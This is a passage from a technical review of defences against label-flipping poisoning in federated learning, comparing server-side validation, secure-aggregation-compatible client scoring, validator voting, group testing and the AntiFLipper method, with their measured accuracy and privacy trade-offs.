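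The server's extra computation depends mostly on the number of predictions it makes. Zeno runs the current model and 20 candidates on four images each, or 84 predictions per round. FedVal with ten clients and ten examples per class needs about 1,000, before it searches for the best $s_2$. Loss-based clustering needed about 50,000 on CIFAR-10. FLTrust makes no predictions for the clients' models but trains one of its own. This added 6.4% to the running time of the sketch experiment, which trained only the last layer. For the network with 11 million parameters, Rahman and colleagues measured 467 milliseconds of server time per round, about a quarter of it for training, compared with 34 milliseconds for FedAvg. The clients' own training still takes much longer.

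Privacy is the harder problem, because the server has to see each client's update to score it. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any of them separately, which limits how much they reveal about any one client's labels. All of these defences, at least in their basic form, require giving up that protection. The class-by-class tests also reveal roughly which classes a client's data contains, because under strong skew its model does well on those classes and badly on the rest.

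Valadi and colleagues stress that FedVal needs no extra information from clients, and it still worked when they shortened the updates and added random noise. They don't calculate how much privacy these changes give. Someone also has to provide the server with its own examples. Perifanis and Pavlidis could keep some back because they had trained their model centrally first. Hospitals or banks that chose federated learning because they can't share their records may be unable to give the server a few hundred real ones.

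## Client accuracy reports and checks on the shared model

A server without labelled examples can ask the clients to test models, since they hold all the data. But each client tests a model against its own labels, which may be unusual or false, and a malicious client can lie about the result. Secure aggregation makes testing harder because it hides individual updates from the server.

### What remains testable

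Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, list the models that anyone can evaluate when secure aggregation covers all clients. Let $M_0$ be the shared model before a round, $U_i$ client $i$'s share of the combined update, and $M=M_0+\sum_i U_i$ the new shared model. The server has only $M_0$ and $M$. Client $i$ can also compute $M_0+U_i$, which applies its own update alone, and $M-U_i$, the new model without it. A server that runs secure aggregation separately for smaller groups gets something in between:

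| Object of the test | What a bad result shows | What the server gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| One client's update | This client's update does harm | Every update, unless the test itself runs under encryption |
| Combined update of a group | Someone in the group does harm | One sum per group |
| New shared model | Something went wrong in this round | One sum for all clients |

An obvious score for client $i$ is the accuracy that the new model loses without its update, but only client $i$ can compute that, so it could report any number it liked. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore propose a score called Everybody-Else. Each client reports how much all the *other* clients contributed,

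$$R_i=\bigl[v(M)-v(M_0+U_i)\bigr]+\bigl[v(M-U_i)-v(M_0)\bigr]$$

where $v$ is accuracy on a test set that all clients share. The server then computes each client's score from the other clients' reports. In a test with nine clients, eight honest ones with similar data and one that flipped labels, the malicious client got the lowest score almost as often as with a method that needs every individual update.

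The protection against lying is limited because the server rescales the scores to a fixed total, which makes client $i$'s score proportional to $1-R_i/\sum_j R_j$. A client that reports a low $R_i$ lowers everyone else's score and so raises its own. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower others' scores this way, and suggest replacing the sum with a median.

Cryptography can also let individual updates be tested without anyone seeing them. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), each client splits its update and some of its labelled examples into random-looking pieces and sends them to several computers. The computers can calculate with the hidden values together, but none can read them alone. If $m$ clients are malicious, the computers test each update on the examples of $2m+1$ randomly chosen clients and measure how much it raises accuracy over the old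 model. They drop the most extreme scores, average the rest, keep the best updates and reveal only their sum.

Choi and colleagues had 10 of 100 clients flip their labels on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. The model reached 78% accuracy with their accuracy test, and 79% to 80% with simple limits on an update's length or its distance from a reference. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the accuracy test as a defence against label flipping. The test did help against updates crafted to evade each defence, where the model reached 73% accuracy, compared with 29% or less with the simple limits.

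### Clients vote on the new model

The defence in Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, tests only the shared model, so it works with ordinary secure aggregation. In each round, the server sends the new model and the last $\ell+1$ accepted models to ten randomly chosen clients. Each of these validators then follows the same steps:

1. For each model and each class, it measures how often the model gets examples of that class wrong and how often it wrongly predicts that class.
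2. It calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next.
3. It compares the latest change with the earlier ones. If the latest change is unusually isolated, it votes to reject the new model.

If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one. This is still outlier detection, but it compares successive models on one client's data instead of comparing clients with one another, so an honest client with unusual data doesn't stand out.

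The quorum $q$ has to allow for liars and for honest mistakes. Suppose $n_M$ of $n$ validators are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly. Andreina and colleagues require

$$n_M+(1-\rho)(n-n_M)\;<\;q\;\le\;\rho\,(n-n_M)$$

The left side is the number of votes that could wrongly reject a clean model, and the right side is the number of honest votes against a poisoned one. With ten validators, two of them malicious, and $\rho=0.75$, the quorum $q$ can be 5 or 6. With $\rho=0.5$, no quorum works, since $q$ would have to be more than 6 and at most 4.

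Label skew lowers $\rho$, because a validator with no fox examples can't notice that the model has stopped recognising foxes. If only three of ten validators have fox examples, they can't reach a quorum of five, however badly the model does on foxes. But the formula is too strict in using the same $\rho$ for missed attacks and false alarms. A validator with no fox examples would miss the attack but has no particular reason to reject a clean model, so a lower quorum could work if few validators are malicious.

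Andreina and colleagues tested the votes against label flipping on FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients and mild skew (α = 0.9). With a history length of $\ell=20$, the votes caught every attack and raised no false alarms at any quorum from 3 to 9. With $\ell=10$, they missed every attack. The longer history requires a lot of data per validator, since 21 models of about 10 megabytes each total about 200 megabytes, or about 20 with compression.

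This attack was much more abrupt than ordinary label flipping. After a long period of clean training, one client relabelled a whole class and crafted its update to replace the shared model in a single round. Clients that flip labels in every round from the start would probably change the error rates less from one round to the next. The poisoned models would also enter the history that validators use as their standard of normal behaviour.

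### From a bad round to a bad client

When the validators reject a model, the rejection doesn't identify which client caused the problem. The server discards the honest updates along with the harmful one, and the malicious client can return in the next round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each round uses ten clients chosen at random, about a third of rounds include no malicious client. With 40 malicious clients, fewer than one round in 200 does, so training would practically stop if a single poisoned update were enough to trigger a rejection.

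The server can still get some information about individual clients from which ones took part in each round. Suppose clients' effects on accuracy add up. A round with clients A and B lowers accuracy by 4 points, a round with A and C also lowers it by 4, and a round with B and C raises it by 2. The only solution is that A lowers accuracy by 5 points and B and C each raise it by 1.

Real training is noisier, and its gains shrink over time, so *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) scores clients with rough rules instead of solving equations. All clients in a round gain a point if the model improved more than in the round before. They lose a point if it improved less than in the round after, and another if it got worse. After 100 rounds with five clients, two active at a time, a client that reversed its updates scored 23 to 27 points below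 the honest ones. With 100 clients, ten active at a time, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points.

The method needs a small test set and a group of participants that changes between rounds, because clients that all take part in every round get the same score. Pejó and colleagues used only IID data, since a skewed split would itself have made some clients look worse. They regard the method mainly as a privacy leak, because it reveals information about individual clients that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

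### Testing overlapping groups

Group testing comes from medicine, where a laboratory can test pooled blood samples and work out who is infected from the pattern of results. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated learning. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, uses secure aggregation to get one combined model per group, and tests each model.

In a small example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group fails its test, the suspects are clients 1 and 4, because client 2's other group passed. If both groups fail, client 2 alone could be responsible, but so could one client from each group. A decoding algorithm compares such explanations and allows for wrong test results.

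Overlapping groups can leak individual updates. If one group contained clients 1, 2 and 3 and another contained clients 1 and 2, the server could subtract the second group's sum from the first's and get client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups that prevent this. In their main set-up, 15 clients form eight groups of four, and no combination of the sums isolates fewer than four clients. The clients therefore have the privacy of secure aggregation among four participants, not 15.

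The server needs some way to test the groups, and in the experiments it used 100 labelled examples. It measured each group model's accuracy on the source class, combined this with a summary of the last layer's weights, and clustered the groups. The cluster with the highest accuracy passed and all other groups failed. The server ran the procedure only once, early in training. These are the results with five malicious clients out of 15:

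| Data and attack | Measure | No defence | Group testing | Removing exactly the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, horses to deer | Attack success rate | 38.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| | Global accuracy | 78.1% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Skin images, skewed, melanoma to mole | Attack success rate | 38.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| | Mean accuracy per class | 60.3% | 54.9% | 61.0% |

Group testing stopped most of the damage on CIFAR-10, though it also removed enough honest clients to lower global accuracy. On the skin images, it reduced the attack success rate further than removing only the attackers would have. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that the server also removed some honest clients whose unusual data pushed the model towards one diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points as a result. A second version of the method first estimates the number of malicious clients and removes only that many.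 Its accuracy on the skin images was 61.4%, but the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 18.6%.

Group tests stop being informative when too many clients are malicious. With one malicious client out of 15, a given group of four is clean (has no malicious clients) 73% of the time. With five, it is clean only 15% of the time, so on average about one of the eight groups is clean. The test also compares groups only with each other, so the least damaged group passes even if every group contains an attacker.

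### AntiFLipper

Rahman and colleagues designed their defence, AntiFLipper, for a server that sees individual updates but has no labelled data. Before training in each round, every client tests the current shared model on its own examples. The client then reports the model's overall accuracy $a_j$ and, for each class $k$, the number of examples $n_{jk}$ and the number of correct predictions $c_{jk}$. For ten classes, the report takes 84 bytes.

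A client with wrong labels should report a low accuracy, because the model's correct predictions count as errors. But so should an honest client whose examples come mostly from classes that the model finds hard. AntiFLipper therefore subtracts the accuracy that the server would expect for the client's mix of classes. To find it, the server first pools all the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class $k$:

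$$\hat A_k=\frac{\sum_i \tau_i c_{ik}}{\sum_i \tau_i n_{ik}}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the server's current trust in client $i$. If there are $K$ classes and $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of client $j$'s examples with label $k$, the client's *residual* is

$$r_j=a_j-\bigl(\pi_{j1}\hat A_1+\dots+\pi_{jK}\hat A_K\bigr)$$

For example, a two-class model might recognise 90% of dogs and 60% of foxes. Three clients hold 100 pictures each. Client C has 60 dogs and 40 foxes but labels them all "dog". The model classifies 54 of C's dogs and 16 of its foxes as "dog". These 70 match C's labels, so C reports an accuracy of 70%.

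| Client | Labels (dog / fox) | Reported accuracy | Residual with true class accuracies | Residual with pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 / 20 | 84% | 0 | +8 points |
| B | 20 / 80 | 66% | 0 | +2 points |
| C (malicious) | 100 / 0 | 70% | −20 points | −10 points |

The honest client B has the lowest raw accuracy, but C has the worst residual. The last column covers the case where the server has to estimate the class accuracies from the reports and trusts all clients equally. C supplies half of all the "dog" labels, so its errors lower the estimated accuracy for dogs from 90% to 80%, which hides half of C's shortfall.

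The server then raises or lowers each client's trust by 0.1 times the squared distance between its residual and the average residual. With 20 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.05. A client whose residual is 50 points below average loses 0.025, half of its trust, in one round. If the gap is 10 points, it loses only 0.001.

AntiFLipper also checks the direction of each client's update to the last layer. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of these updates and computes the cosine of the angle between it and each client's update. If a client's cosine is below the typical value by about three standard deviations (estimated with medians), the server assigns that client the worst residual of the round. After two warm-up rounds, the server flags a client each round it fails the direction check or has very low trust, and it can exclude a client with six flags. The server excludes at most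 40% of clients and averages the rest, weighted by trust.

### What the correction adds

Rahman and colleagues first ran CIFAR-10 without any attackers, so every exclusion was a mistake. With raw accuracy reports and strong skew (α = 0.1), the server excluded 18.3 of 20 honest clients on average, and accuracy fell to 16.3%. Even at α = 0.5, it excluded 16. Exclusions probably lead to more exclusions, because once the server drops clients with many examples of a hard class, the model gets worse at that class and the remaining clients that have it report lower accuracy too. With the correction and the direction check, the server excluded no clients at α = 0.1.

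Other tests have the same weakness. In *PoCQ* (2026), which studies federated learning without a central server, two earlier validation methods excluded between 10% and 80% of honest updates when there was no attack. The paper's own method excluded less than 1%.

AntiFLipper avoided wrong exclusions but still lost accuracy. With no attackers and α = 0.1, it reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for an equally weighted average and 59.7% for FedAvg weighted by client size. Since no client was excluded, the loss must come mainly from the unequal trust weights.

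At moderate skew (α = 1), with 8 of 20 clients flipping all their labels, AntiFLipper reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for FLTrust, and caught every attacker without excluding an honest client. The server could exclude at most eight clients, so catching all eight attackers guaranteed that no honest client was excluded. When 10% to 30% of clients were malicious, AntiFLipper still caught all of them but excluded up to 14% of the honest ones.

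Rahman and colleagues also ran the parts of the method separately. The columns on false reports give results for attackers who trained on flipped labels but tested the model on their original labels and reported those results.

| Version | Accuracy, α = 1 | Attackers caught, α = 1, false reports | Honest clients excluded, α = 0.1, no attack | Attackers caught, α = 0.1, true reports | Attackers caught, α = 0.1, false reports |
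|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | 71.0% | 67% | 92% | 88% | – |
| Corrected reports | 70.7% | 62% | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| Direction check alone | 72.2% | 100% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| AntiFLipper (both) | 72.0% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 4% |

At moderate skew, the direction check alone did as well as the whole method. That check is an outlier detector that compares clients' updates with one another. The headline result of 72.0% therefore mostly shows that an outlier detector limited to the last layer can succeed where the study's other outlier detectors failed. It is not evidence that accuracy reports are better than outlier detection.

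Under strong skew, honest updates point in so many directions that the direction check caught only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs, while the corrected reports caught 23. Raw reports caught 21 but also excluded 94% of the honest clients. AntiFLipper reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the equally weighted average, and reduced the attack success rate from 18.7% to 7.5%. Accuracy varied by about 12 points between runs, but AntiFLipper was ahead of the equally weighted average in all three.

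### When catching attackers doesn't help

Rahman and colleagues also tested attackers that flipped only some of their labels, with α = 1 and 40% of clients malicious. AntiFLipper still caught every attacker, but more slowly. It needed 15 rounds on average for full flips, 24 when attackers flipped half of their labels, and 39 when they flipped a quarter.

Undefended averaging was still slightly more accurate than AntiFLipper, reaching 71.9% against 71.3% with half of the labels flipped, and 73.6% against 72.1% with a quarter flipped. When an attacker flips a quarter of its labels, the other three quarters are still right, and excluding the attacker removes those examples from training too. The attackers also flipped a new random selection every round, so the model trained on most of their examples more often with the right label than with the wrong one. An attacker that always flipped the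 same examples, or a single class, might do more damage.

Good detection therefore does not necessarily improve the model. In these runs, excluding such clients lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points, though an operator might still want to exclude them, for instance because they could attack harder later.

### False reports

A malicious client can train on flipped labels but test the model on the original ones and report that accuracy. In the first round, this report looks exactly like an honest client's, so a method that uses only reports cannot tell them apart. In later rounds, the shared model has learned from the attacker's flipped examples and tends to do slightly worse on their original labels. Reports alone therefore still caught about two thirds of the lying attackers at moderate skew, and the direction check caught the rest.

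Under strong skew, AntiFLipper caught only 1 of 24 attackers that lied, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than without a defence. The correction contributed to this by making attackers harder to distinguish from honest clients. Before the correction, a randomly chosen attacker had a lower reported accuracy than a randomly chosen honest client 64% to 73% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 46% to 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

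In the two-class example, suppose client C still labels 100 pictures "dog", but the other clients have only ten dogs between them. The pooled accuracy for dogs is then 79 out of 110, or 72%. C reports 70%, so its residual shrinks from −20 points to about −2, which is well within chance for 100 pictures. In general, if an attacker supplies a share $w$ of the examples with a label, its residual is only $1-w$ times its shortfall relative to the other clients on that label.

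The correction attributes low accuracy on a class to the class itself, which protects an honest client with many hard examples. When one client supplies most of a class, the server can't distinguish a hard class from wrong labels, so the correction also protects an attacker. Such attackers are the most dangerous, because a flip does the most damage when it covers more than half of a class. A false report leaves only a faint trace even before the correction, but attackers that reported truthfully were still easy to catch under strong skew, probably because a full flip causes such a large shortfall in accuracy that enough of it remains afterward.

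Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating each class's accuracy without the client under test, or with a method less affected by extreme reports, but they haven't tested either idea. In the example, leaving out C would restore the estimate of 90% for dogs and C's full shortfall of 20 points. But if a second attacker had the same data as C, each would lower the estimate used to judge the other, and the shortfall would again be about 2 points. A median over clients would also fail whenever most of the clients with a given label are malicious, which takes few attackers when few clients have that label. If only one client has a class, excluding that client leaves nothing to compare it with, whether it is honest or not.

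Reporting class counts also reduces privacy, because a hospital's report would show the server how often the hospital diagnoses each disease. Rahman and colleagues propose a variant, not yet implemented, in which secure aggregation gives the server only the pooled counts. The server would send back the estimated class accuracies, and each client would compute its own residual and return only that number.

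This would hide the counts but not the updates, because the server needs each client's last-layer update for the direction check. To hide the updates too, the server would have to drop that check and rely on corrected reports alone, which caught 62% of lying attackers at moderate skew and none under strong skew. Lying would also become easier, since a client could send a harmless-looking residual without inventing class counts to match.
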